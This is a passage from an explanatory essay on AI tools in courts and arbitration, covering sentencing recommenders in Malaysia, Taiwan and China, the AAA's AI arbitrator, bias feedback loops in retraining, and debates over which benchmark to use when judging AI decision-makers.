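Reported cases show the same variety. In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), the tool recommended 10 months in prison for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate gave 12 months to deter other offenders, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. In a 2025 appeal, a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine argued that his 10-month sentence, which the tool had recommended, was excessive, but the High Court upheld it. The tool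 had therefore recommended the same term for 0.07 grams as for 0.01 grams, although the defendants may have differed in other ways.

Judges followed the recommendation in a third of cases, which suggests that they don't obey it blindly, though some may defer more than others. Hamid Ismail, a lawyer whose client received a recommended sentence that Ismail considered too harsh, told Reuters that "the AI acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its advice without question. Ismail also argued that using the tool is unconstitutional because the criminal procedure code doesn't provide for it.

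The algorithm does not appear to be public, so Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesize its basic components from what the *Denis* judgment disclosed.

In July 2021 the judiciary announced that it would introduce the tool in stages across Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live. The tool's recommendations on the peninsula were based on sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak, so any bias particular to those courts could spread to courts that did not have it. The expansion seems to have stalled. According to Malay Mail (2025), the chief justice said in December 2025 that judges in Sabah and Sarawak were using AI for sentencing but that the judiciary was still exploring it for the peninsula.

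### Taiwan's sentencing databases

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, has built three generations of sentencing systems. Yi-Yi Lee, a Taiwanese judge, describes them in a chapter of *Digitalising Courts in Asia* (de Souza and Wellhausen, 2025).

The first, released to judges in 2012, was a search tool. Experienced judges listed the factors that matter for each crime, and law graduates read past judgments and tagged them. A judge could then select the factors in a new case and see the sentences given in past cases that shared them. But the number of matches fell quickly as the judge added factors. In one fraud search, three factors produced 2,826 matches, and adding a fourth, that the offender had been in financial difficulty, cut them to 246.

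The second system, which the Judicial Yuan opened to the public in 2018, used regression to estimate how much each factor adds to or subtracts from a sentence. It could therefore suggest a sentence even when no past case matched. A focus group of judges, prosecutors, lawyers, academics and civil society groups then reviewed the estimates and adjusted any that seemed unreasonable.

This adjustment can correct a bias that all the judges share. If judges had been giving too little weight to a victim's mental illness, for example, the focus group could increase that weight. But the group can only adjust factors on the list, so if ethnicity isn't listed, a bias against a minority could stay hidden in the estimates for other factors. The group's members may also be biased.

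Since February 2023, judges have had a third system, in which software does the tagging. One version searches by facts. In the other, judges enter whether they view matters such as the defendant's character favorably, unfavorably or neutrally, and see the sentences that past judges gave when they took the same view. A judge who is unfairly suspicious of a defendant's character will therefore see harsher sentences, which may seem to confirm the judge's opinion.

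Lee reports that professional judges relied little on the first two systems. The Supreme Court has also discouraged their use. After the High Court overturned a sentence partly because it departed from the systems' results without explanation, the Supreme Court agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning. It held that judges must concentrate on the case before them and ignore irrelevant information from other cases, including sentences shown in the systems. Reliance may grow now that laypeople sit alongside professional judges in some trials, as they have since 2023. Lee expects that people without sentencing experience may be more willing to accept a system's suggestion.

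### A model that drafts Taiwanese rulings

The Judicial Yuan also worked with Chunghwa Telecom on a model that drafts whole rulings. In 2023 an anonymous source told the Taipei Times that the developers had trained a language model called MT5 on rulings from 1996 to 2021, and that a trial would begin soon. The model would handle cases of drunk driving and assisting fraud, which are common and relatively simple. The judge would choose the verdict, say whether the defendant had confessed and select the applicable law. The model would then write the facts, the reasons and the legal citations, and use precedent to gauge the sentence. After reviewing the draft, the judge could immediately enter it as the ruling.

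The Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and other groups objected before the system's trial run. According to the Taipei Times, they complained that the Judicial Yuan had not said which years the training documents came from, who stored the data or how the contractor would deal with biased information. They wanted lawyers, prosecutors and others to have access to the training database so that the public could examine it for bias. The Judicial Yuan replied that judges keep the final say over facts, law and sentence.

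That reply doesn't address the groups' objection to the drafting process, in which the judge picks a result and the model supplies the reasons. Writing out the reasons can show a judge that a conclusion doesn't hold up, and a judge who only reads a fluent draft may lose that check. The reasons would also be less useful to researchers, because the wording would no longer reliably reflect the judge's own thinking. These were plans in 2023 and don't establish that Taiwanese courts use the model today.

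### Warnings about unusual sentences in China

In China, local courts commission their own AI systems for sentencing, usually from technology companies, and there is no national system. Xiaohan Liang describes several of the local systems in another chapter of de Souza and Wellhausen. Shanghai's 206 System, which iFLYTEK built in 2017, is trained on past criminal cases and recommends sentences to judges and prosecutors. Courts in several other provinces have adopted similar iFLYTEK systems.

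Some courts also check the judge's sentence against a prediction. The platform of the High People's Court in Jiangsu province collects the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates how far the judge's sentence deviates from it. A deviation above a fixed threshold triggers a warning. The threshold is often between 5% and 30%, and Liang reports that nobody has given a rationale for these figures. If the software company sets the default threshold, it influences how much discretion judges have.

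The warnings are meant to discourage arbitrary and corrupt sentencing, and one could well expose a judge who took a bribe to halve a sentence. But they can also preserve a bias that judges share. Suppose a model has learned the 3-month bias of the invented court described earlier, and so predicts 27 months for a minority burglar whose case merits 24. With a 10% threshold, the tool warns a judge who gives the correct 24 months, 11% below the prediction, but not one who gives 29 months, 7% above it.

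Critics in China have called for courts to limit AI suggestions to simple cases and to give reasons for them. Reasons might help a judge spot a bad suggestion, but neither measure would make the suggestions less biased. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion instructing that AI must never replace a judge's decision and that users may decline its help. The opinion also allows courts to use AI results when supervising judges. A judge may find it harder to ignore an AI warning that goes to their superiors than to decline a recommendation.

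Judges may rarely use some of this software. Liang reports that some do not know their court has a tool for finding similar cases, and that others find it inadequate. But development continues, and in 2024 a court in Suzhou launched an assistant that keeps learning as new cases accumulate.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, a private alternative to court, the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labeled by experts, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025). An AAA official told the firm that "the system is designed to replicate a human judgment".

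Both parties must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. They submit their arguments and evidence, and the software summarizes them. The parties can correct the summaries, a protection that litigants usually lack when a judge writes up the facts. The software then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page.

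They therefore can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed. The document may be the same whether the arbitrator reviewed the draft carefully or signed it quickly. The AAA could address this by publishing how often arbitrators change a draft's result, though a low figure might mean either that the drafts are good or that arbitrators trust them too much.

Race and sex matter less in disputes between companies, but other biases are possible. For example, arbitrators might tend to favor main contractors over subcontractors when interpreting delay clauses. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that a system trained on such awards may learn this tendency and reproduce it in its drafts. Because awards are often confidential, the training data may also be incomplete or selective, and researchers can't check confidential awards for bias as they can published court rulings.

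The AAA says a governance committee oversees ethics and the model's outputs, and that the human arbitrator checks every output for fairness. It estimates that the system cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%, but gives no comparable figures for bias. In *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AAA said the system was still limited to two-party, documents-only construction disputes, and that it expected to expand the system later that year.

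The AAA also offers a simulator that uses the same technology to model how an arbitrator might decide a case that has not yet been filed. If the simulator is biased against subcontractors, some of them may settle for less or give up. The harm would not appear in the published or stored decisions, as with court cases that settle.

### How a model's bias returns to its training data

Once judges use a model's recommendations, their rulings partly reflect the model. If developers then retrain the model on those rulings, it learns partly from its own earlier output.

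Suppose that each sentence is a weighted average of the model's recommendation and the sentence the judge would have given without it. The weight on the recommendation is *w*, so 0 means the judge ignores it and 1 means the judge copies it. If a model trained only on the new rulings learns their average bias, then

model's next bias = *w* × model's present bias + (1 − *w*) × judges' own bias

A model could learn to add 3 months to minority defendants' sentences. If the judges' own bias then disappeared, perhaps because a new generation had replaced them, the second term would be zero and each retraining would multiply the model's bias by *w*.

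| Times retrained | Model's bias if *w* = 0.5 | Model's bias if *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 1 | 1.5 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 0.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 0.4 months | 2.2 months |
| 4 | 0.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 5 | 0.1 months | 1.8 months |

If judges give the recommendation half the weight, the bias halves each round and soon becomes negligible. If they give it 90% of the weight, more than half of the bias remains after five rounds. If each round needs five years of cases, the period covered by the Malaysian tool's training data, five rounds would take 25 years, during which judges with no bias of their own would give defendants biased sentences.

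Heavy reliance also makes a correction last longer. Suppose that developers remove all bias from the model, but judges would still add 3 months on their own. After one retraining, the model's bias is 1.5 months if *w* is 0.5 and only 0.3 months if *w* is 0.9. Either way, it eventually climbs back toward 3 months unless developers correct the model again. Under this formula, the bias never rises above the higher of its starting level and the judges' own level, and *w* only affects how fast it moves from the first to the second.

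Real courts could do worse, because the formula leaves several things out:

- Developers may keep the old rulings in the training data. If old and new rulings each make up half of it, the model's bias after the first retraining is 2.25 months instead of 1.5 when *w* is 0.5.
- Judges may not give every recommendation the same weight. If they correct recommendations that are too harsh for majority defendants but accept them for minority defendants, a gap can appear even if the recommendations themselves are unbiased.
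- The recommendations may change what judges think. A magistrate who learns sentencing from the tool may come to share its bias, so the judges' own bias might never reach zero.
- A model that gives only the likelier of two rulings can enlarge a gap between groups, as the invented bail court showed.

*w* is also hard to measure. The Malaysian figure of one third can't be used for *w*, because a judge who follows a recommendation may have agreed with it anyway, and one who departs from it may still have moved toward it. In the *Denis* case, the tool recommended 10 months and the magistrate gave 12. If the magistrate would have given 12 months without the tool, *w* was 0, and if 14, it was 0.5.

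Courts could estimate *w* by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and comparing those rulings with the rest. Developers could also retrain the model only on those cases, so that it would not learn from its own output. The model would still learn any bias the judges had, and withholding its advice might seem unfair if the advice is good.

When judges rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their decisions become more similar, which Lee calls a narrowing effect. In the invented court, overall severity alone made Judge A's sentences 8 months longer than Judge B's. If both gave a shared recommendation 90% of the weight, the difference would shrink to 0.8 months. This would benefit defendants, whose sentences would depend less on which judge they got. But methods that use differences between judges to detect bias, such as the one Arnold and colleagues applied to bail, would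 have less variation to use.

### What the law requires of training data

The rules in Asia mostly concern who makes the decision. China's 2022 opinion keeps responsibility with the judge, and Malaysia's codes of judicial ethics require judges to be independent and avoid bias. As of July 2026, Malaysia had no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings. A bill with stricter testing and human oversight for high-risk AI should reach parliament early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The Blavatnik School of Government reviewed public documents about the bill in July and found no provisions on AI in criminal procedure.

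The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates training data. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, or if it is intended for similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. Sentencing recommenders and drafting tools would normally count as high-risk, but software for purely administrative tasks would not. The Act can also apply to foreign developers, for example if they put a system on the EU market.

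Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These standards are less clear when applied to rulings, because a complete collection of a court's sentencing decisions can still contain a shared bias, and the data alone can't be used to identify which decisions are errors.

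Detecting bias against an ethnic group usually requires knowing who belongs to it. Article 10 therefore lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This could help developers who want to do more than delete such data. However, France's ban on profiling judges would still restrict attempts to trace a bias to particular judges.

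The Act also covers feedback, where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Article 10 gives special importance to biases in such data. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use, as Suzhou's assistant does, to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of biased outputs feeding back into the system. A sensible first step would be to record which rulings judges made with the tool, so that developers could exclude them or give them less weight.

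The Act exempts from these duties certain systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that audits finished judgments might qualify, but one that warns judges before they finalize a sentence probably would not, because it is meant to influence the decision.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026, with an extension to August 2, 2030 for systems that public authorities were already using. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The 2024 version may therefore be out of date, and courts and developers can check the deadline in the current consolidated text.

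## Whether human judgment is a fair benchmark for AI

To decide whether any of these systems is good enough to use, a court needs a benchmark, or a standard for scoring the system's decisions. Developers usually use judges' own rulings. If judges are biased, that benchmark is biased too, but the alternatives also have problems.

### Three questions about accuracy

Someone who asks whether an AI judge is accurate may want to know whether it matches human judges, does better than the judges it would replace, or is good enough to decide cases at all. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another.

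The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews the decisions of US immigration judges, and people who lose there can go to a federal appeals court. According to *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025), one of those courts noted in 2005 that it had reversed the Board, wholly or partly, in 40% of cases over the previous year. An AI system that matched the Board perfectly would have made the same mistakes. One that the court reversed in only 30% of cases would have been better than the Board, but arguably still not good enough to decide who gets deported.

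A system may also be good enough without being as good as a judge. In a dispute over a small unpaid bill, both sides might prefer a slightly less accurate ruling this week to a better one in two years.

### Why a copy of the judges scores highest

Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 yes-or-no rulings, and that bias changed the result in 100 of them. The table compares three models.

| Model | Agrees with the 900 fair rulings | Agrees with the 100 biased rulings | Score | Share of cases decided correctly |
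|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judges | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Unbiased | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the bias and makes other mistakes | 800 | 100 | 90% | 80% |

A developer who picks the model with the highest score will pick the copy. The other two models score the same, although one is always right and the other is wrong in a fifth of cases.

More test cases from the same judges wouldn't help, and a developer who knew which 100 rulings were wrong would already have a better benchmark. Counterfactual testing changes one fact in a case at a time. It avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require correct answers, but it can't reveal that a system is too harsh on everyone.

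For some purposes, matching human judges is the right test. A lawyer who wants to tell a client what sentence to expect needs a prediction that includes the judge's biases. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study of language models, reports encouraging results for prediction: the models' predicted sentences correlated strongly with those that courts had imposed and were similarly severe overall. The study also suggests that models could assist judges with sentencing, but the match alone doesn't support this, since a model that reproduced the courts' biases would match their sentences too. Hu and colleagues even found more biases in the models whose sentences were closer to the real ones, although those models may just have been more consistent.

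### The average judge

When many judges sentence the same defendant, averaging their sentences removes most of the noise, so the average is a steadier benchmark than one judge's sentence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study accepted by *Justice Quarterly*, 123 retired judges gave sentences in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the same cases with several kinds of prompt. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and every model came closer to the judges' average than the judges did.

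The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. They call the average a "conservative benchmark" and argue that models which beat judges on it are closer to "any plausible ground truth".

A model that matches the judges' average sentence exactly has a smaller error than the judges typically do, whatever the correct sentence is. Suppose that the judges' average is 60 months, their sentences have a standard deviation of 20 months, and the correct sentence is 40 months (all invented figures). The model's error is 20 months. The judges' typical error combines a shared bias of 20 months with noise of 20 months, which gives √(20² + 20²), or about 28 months.

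But a model can beat the judges on this benchmark without matching their average. A model that gives 70 months is only 10 months from the average, half the judges' typical distance, but it is 30 months from the correct sentence, which is worse than the judges' typical error. If judges share a large bias and a model is even more biased in the same direction, it can beat them on the benchmark and still be less accurate than they are.

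The test is also fairly easy to pass. In this example, someone who guessed 70 months without reading the file would have come closer to the average than most judges. The study is good evidence that the models were more consistent than the judges. Greater consistency would benefit defendants whose sentences now depend on which judge they get. But being close to the average doesn't make a model fair, because the average contains any bias that the judges share.

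### A majority of judges

Hasday proposes software that predicts how each judge on a court would rule and then gives the majority's ruling. The justification is the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to questions with two possible answers. If voters decide independently, adding more of them makes the majority more reliable when each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable when each is more likely to be wrong.

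| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge has a 60% chance of being right | Majority is right if each judge has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Hasday assumes that judges do better than chance because governments select them for their legal expertise. That is plausible for most cases, but a court could be right 90% of the time overall and still usually be wrong in cases involving one group of litigants. In those cases, following the majority would make a common error nearly certain.

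It isn't always clear what the majority view is, either. In Hasday's example, judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion, and judge C is certain to deny it. Counting each judge's more likely ruling gives two votes to one for granting. But if the court assigned one of the three at random, the chance of a denial would be five in nine. Hasday prefers the second method in theory but warns that it may give too much influence to predictable judges, which would include a judge who always rules against one kind of litigant.

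### The legally correct answer

Some legal questions have answers that don't depend on what judges usually do. If a statute sets a maximum of three years and the judge gives four, the sentence is wrong. The choice-of-law experiment described earlier used such answers as its benchmark, so researchers could score the models and the judges separately. This works less well for standards such as "reasonable care" or the best interests of a child, because competent lawyers disagree about what those standards require.

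Even when a rule is precise and the facts are clear, people can disagree about the right call. In baseball, a pitch the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone, a space above home plate. Hasday reports that human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even critics of the automated system used in the minor leagues concede that it is more accurate. But when the system applied the written rule exactly, it called strikes on pitches that barely clipped the zone. Umpires usually called those pitches balls, as players and fans expected. The league then changed the automated zone from three dimensions to two and continued to debate the corners.

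For disputed questions of law, Hasday suggests scoring human and AI judges by how often a higher court agrees with them. Legal systems already treat higher courts as the authority on what the law means. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court, "we are infallible only because we are final." The Supreme Court reviews only about 0.1% of appeals court decisions, and these are unusual cases, so Hasday proposes that higher courts also review a random sample.

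Using appeals judges' rulings as the benchmark would expose a trial judge's bias if the higher court didn't share it. But the test would still measure agreement with judges, so a bias common to both levels would count as correct. Appeals judges also usually rely on a written record, so they might not notice that a trial judge had unfairly disbelieved a witness.

### What happens afterward

Researchers can use later events, rather than judges' rulings, as a benchmark. Hasday explains that this requires agreement on what the decision is for, a way to measure success, and evidence that the software does better on that measure. Bail comes closest to meeting these conditions, but critics dispute all three. Some argue that reducing racial disparities is as important an aim as preventing missed court dates and new crimes. Others point out that a missed court date may mean a medical emergency or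 a lack of childcare rather than an attempt to flee. Still others doubt that software predicts better than people.

Sentencing has at least four recognized aims: retribution, deterrence, confining dangerous people and rehabilitation. Reoffending rates are some evidence of how well a sentence serves the last two, but they can't show whether it was deserved. They also don't measure mercy. A judge might shorten a sentence because the defendant's child is dying, knowing that this slightly raises the risk of another crime. An outcome benchmark would count that decision as a mistake if the defendant reoffended, and would include no credit for mercy otherwise.

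### Blind evaluation by lawyers

Experts could also evaluate rulings without knowing whether a judge or a program wrote them. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. For example, ten average judges and one program might each decide the same ten cases and write opinions, and a panel of ten experts would compare the opinions. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. It doesn't have to beat the best judge, just as the steam drill didn't have to beat John Henry, because the railroad couldn't hire a whole team of workers as good as he was.

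The panel members, perhaps retired judges, would say which opinions persuaded them. Volokh chose persuasion as the test because people often disagree about what is legally correct, but a reader can still say whether an opinion convinced them that its result was right. If a court also values compassion, it can ask the panel which decisions were most compassionate.

Hasday objects that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. If a park bans vehicles and an official fines a father for bringing a baby stroller, a clever opinion in favor of the fine might make you less sure that the fine was unjust without changing your mind. A one-line opinion against it might reach the right result without affecting your view at all. But Volokh defines persuading readers as getting them to agree, so by that definition the clever opinion failed to persuade you. Hasday's other objection, that people may not agree on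 who the experts are, is harder to answer.

Retired judges may also share the biases of the judges they evaluate. Even an unbiased panel could miss a bias if it read each opinion separately. In the invented court, the panel might be convinced by an opinion giving a minority burglar 27 months and by another giving an otherwise identical majority burglar 24, and it would see the 3-month difference only by comparing them. Volokh recognizes that a program could learn prejudice from its training data and suggests making it ignore race, checking the data, and testing separately for prejudice. The separate test is the most useful of these, since other facts in a case can reveal a defendant's race.

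Volokh proposes a different test for findings of fact. Human judges and the program would assess recorded testimony from cases where conclusive evidence, perhaps discovered later, had shown who was telling the truth. This is a better benchmark than a panel's opinion because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of the witnesses. The test covers only disputes with such evidence, but a system that wrongly disbelieved members of a minority in those cases would probably do so in others.

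Expert readers can also find faults that agreement rates miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how examiners assessed judgments that language models wrote for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Factual correctness averaged 72%, and accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40%. The examiners found that GPT-4.1 wrote well but had "invented a problem not present in the case". Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date. The same kind of examination would still be useful, because a model could invent a legal problem, reach the same result as the judge, and get full marks on a test that measures only agreement.

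### The argument that AI only has to beat human judges

Supporters of AI judges often say it is unfair to demand perfection from software when we don't demand it from people.

1. Someone has to decide cases, and the alternative to an AI judge is a human one.
2. Human judges make mistakes and are sometimes biased.
3. A fair test can show whether an AI system makes fewer mistakes and is less biased.
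4. Some AI system passes that test.
5. No other difference between human and AI judges outweighs this advantage.

Courts should therefore use the system even though it is imperfect. Volokh compares this to self-driving cars, which only have to match ordinary drivers to be useful. Winter, in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, adds that we may even be obliged to adopt AI that is better than human judges.

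The first premise leaves out some options, such as hiring more judges, training them better or using software to audit their rulings. Winter doubts that training can eliminate cognitive biases, but if AI only has to be better than judges, then judges with better training and support don't have to be free of bias to be preferable to AI.

The bail research described earlier supports the second premise. The third depends on finding a benchmark free of the judges' bias. Such a benchmark is possible for some questions, such as whether a witness lied or whether race alone changes a ruling, but much harder to find for the proper length of a sentence.

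The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends the fourth premise for bail. Winter reports his argument that the bail model of Kleinberg and colleagues outperforms real judges "along every dimension that matters". He thinks judges give too much weight to the current charge, treating high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge is minor and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. According to Winter, the model could have jailed 40.8% fewer African Americans without increasing crime.

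A model can jail fewer people in every group and still treat the groups unequally, so "every dimension" goes too far. The New York bail model that Arnold and colleagues tested treated groups less equally than they estimated the city's judges did, so researchers would have to measure equal treatment separately for each model.

### Transparency and double standards

The fifth premise is the most disputed, partly because people expect software to explain itself. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that this expectation may be unrealistic, since much human decision-making is opaque too. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects their argument and sets it out as follows:

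1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, that concern is a mistake.

The first premise is plausible for judges. A judge's written reasons may leave out sympathy or prejudice, and the judge may be unaware of either. The second premise is weaker. If judges and software are both hard to understand, we could ask for more transparency from both, because the opacity of one doesn't excuse the opacity of the other.

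A higher standard for software can also be fair if software can meet it more easily. A court can give software the same case a thousand times with one fact changed, but a judge would remember the first version. It therefore makes sense to require this testing of software even if judges are no more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people.

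A related objection is that software has no reasons for its decisions. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an accurate prediction of a good judge's ruling would come from correlations, such as those with patterns of syntax in legal texts, and so would lack the rationale that a valid decision needs. Volokh replies that we should evaluate what a judge produces, not how the judge produces it. People often can't say with confidence why they reached a judgment either, and they offer explanations they hope will persuade.

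Volokh's reply works if a court only wants good results, but reasons also give the losing side something to challenge. If a tenant loses because the judge thinks a letter arrived late, the tenant can show that it arrived on time. The challenge only helps if the stated reason affected the result, which isn't guaranteed with a human judge or software. With software, the court can check by changing the date of the letter and running the case again.

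### When every court makes the same mistake

A second reply to the fifth premise is that a mistake in a widely used system affects more cases than a mistake by one judge. Peluso Lopes considers this greater risk one reason to reject the idea that human and AI bias are equally problematic.

Suppose courts decide 100,000 cases a year, 10,000 of them involving members of a minority. Judges make mistakes in 8% of cases, spread evenly. A single AI system makes mistakes in only 5%, but all of its mistakes affect the minority.

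| | Mistakes in 10,000 minority cases | Mistakes in 90,000 other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many judges | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| One AI system | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The system makes 3,000 fewer mistakes than the judges but gets half of the minority's cases wrong. A lower average error rate is therefore not enough to show that the system is better.

This objection has good answers. Before adopting a system, courts can count its mistakes separately for each group and reject it if the results are like these. Human mistakes aren't always spread evenly either, because a bias that judges share also recurs from one courtroom to the next, as seems to have happened in New York's bail hearings. Once someone finds a flaw in a system, its developers can correct it in every court at once, which is impossible with hundreds of judges.

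These answers depend on someone being able to look for the flaw, and outsiders can't examine systems like the Malaysian sentencing tool. A correction also wouldn't help people who had already lost their cases unless courts reopened them. Hasday suggests keeping some human judges alongside AI judges so that courts can keep comparing their accuracy. Hasday also suggests having a human decide every case first. The losing side could then appeal to an AI judge, but would face a penalty if the appeal failed. That would discourage appeals except against clear mistakes, and limit the damage a flawed system could do.

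### Responsibility and control

A judge is clearly responsible for a bad ruling, but when software decides, the court may blame the developer, and the developer may blame the data or the way the court used the system. One answer is that judges seldom face personal consequences for their mistakes. In the United States, for example, people generally can't sue judges for damages over their rulings. The usual remedy is an appeal, and a legislature could guarantee an appeal from software to a human judge and specify in advance who must compensate the victims of a faulty system. On this view, the problem is a gap in the law and isn't inherent in AI.

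Control of the system is a more difficult problem. A government that wants different rulings from hundreds of independent judges has to replace or pressure many of them. If every court relies on one system, whoever controls its design can change all the rulings at once. Winter considers this shift of power a greater long-term threat than discrimination or opacity, and warns that AI courts could contribute to digital authoritarianism. Greater accuracy doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse by encouraging courts to rely on the system more. Winter says it remains unclear how to protect judicial independence.

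Replacing judges could also change more than the rulings. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the assumption that decisions and their justifications are a court's only relevant outputs. Another may be people's sense that they were treated fairly. Peluso Lopes cites research by Tom Tyler and others, which found that people accept even unfavorable decisions more readily when they have had a chance to speak and feel that the authorities respect them.

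Hasday replies by citing a study by Benjamin Minhao Chen and colleagues, which found that people's preference for human judges depended more on how accurate and thorough they expected the process to be than on whether litigants felt heard. In minor league baseball, arguments over balls and strikes largely stopped once a machine made the calls. That is some evidence that people will accept accurate machines, but a bad call in baseball matters much less than a prison sentence.

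### When departing from a rule is good judging

In some experiments, language models follow the law more closely than judges do, which can count for or against the models. Posner and Saran ask whether this made GPT-4o a better or worse judge, since it ruled much as law students had, and few people would consider students qualified to be judges. If a park bans vehicles and a judge fines an ambulance driver for entering it to save someone's life, the judge has followed the rule but judged badly, and would still get a perfect score on a benchmark that rewards only rule-following.

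Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that deciding what a legal term means and how it applies always involves value judgments. They also argue that asking a language model for a word's ordinary meaning doesn't remove those judgments, and that the public never gave the model the authority to make them. If they are right, a score for rule-following partly measures agreement with the values of whoever wrote the answer key.

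Hasday argues that developers can program a system to depart from the literal rule if people agree on when a judge should do so. But Katz and Zamir found that models remained far more rigid than people even when told to consider sympathy, so an instruction alone may not be enough. Volokh's panel could reward a system for making sensible exceptions if the panel members recognized them.

In Hasday's view, the strongest objection is that some exceptions work only because nobody has to announce them. Judges may quietly give the benefit of the doubt to lawyers with a reputation for honesty, or relax procedural rules for people without a lawyer. A court might be unwilling to write such favors into a program. Hasday is not convinced that they are worth protecting, because judges disagree about them. For example, some judges may be more lenient toward people without lawyers, while others give their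 cases less attention.

A judge's unwillingness to state a reason publicly is a warning sign of bias, but not proof. A judge may see that a rule would be unjust in a particular case without being able to list in advance every case like it. To tell good judgment from favoritism, researchers could write cases in which following the rule would be plainly unjust and vary only how likable the defendant is.

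| | Likable defendant | Unlikable defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Wise judge | Makes an exception | Makes an exception |
| Biased judge | Makes an exception | Follows the rule |
| Rigid judge | Follows the rule | Follows the rule |

Someone who saw only the likable defendant's case couldn't tell the wise judge from the biased one. The war crimes experiment varied the defendant, and the judges' preference for the sympathetic defendant looks more like bias than wisdom, though the sample was small.
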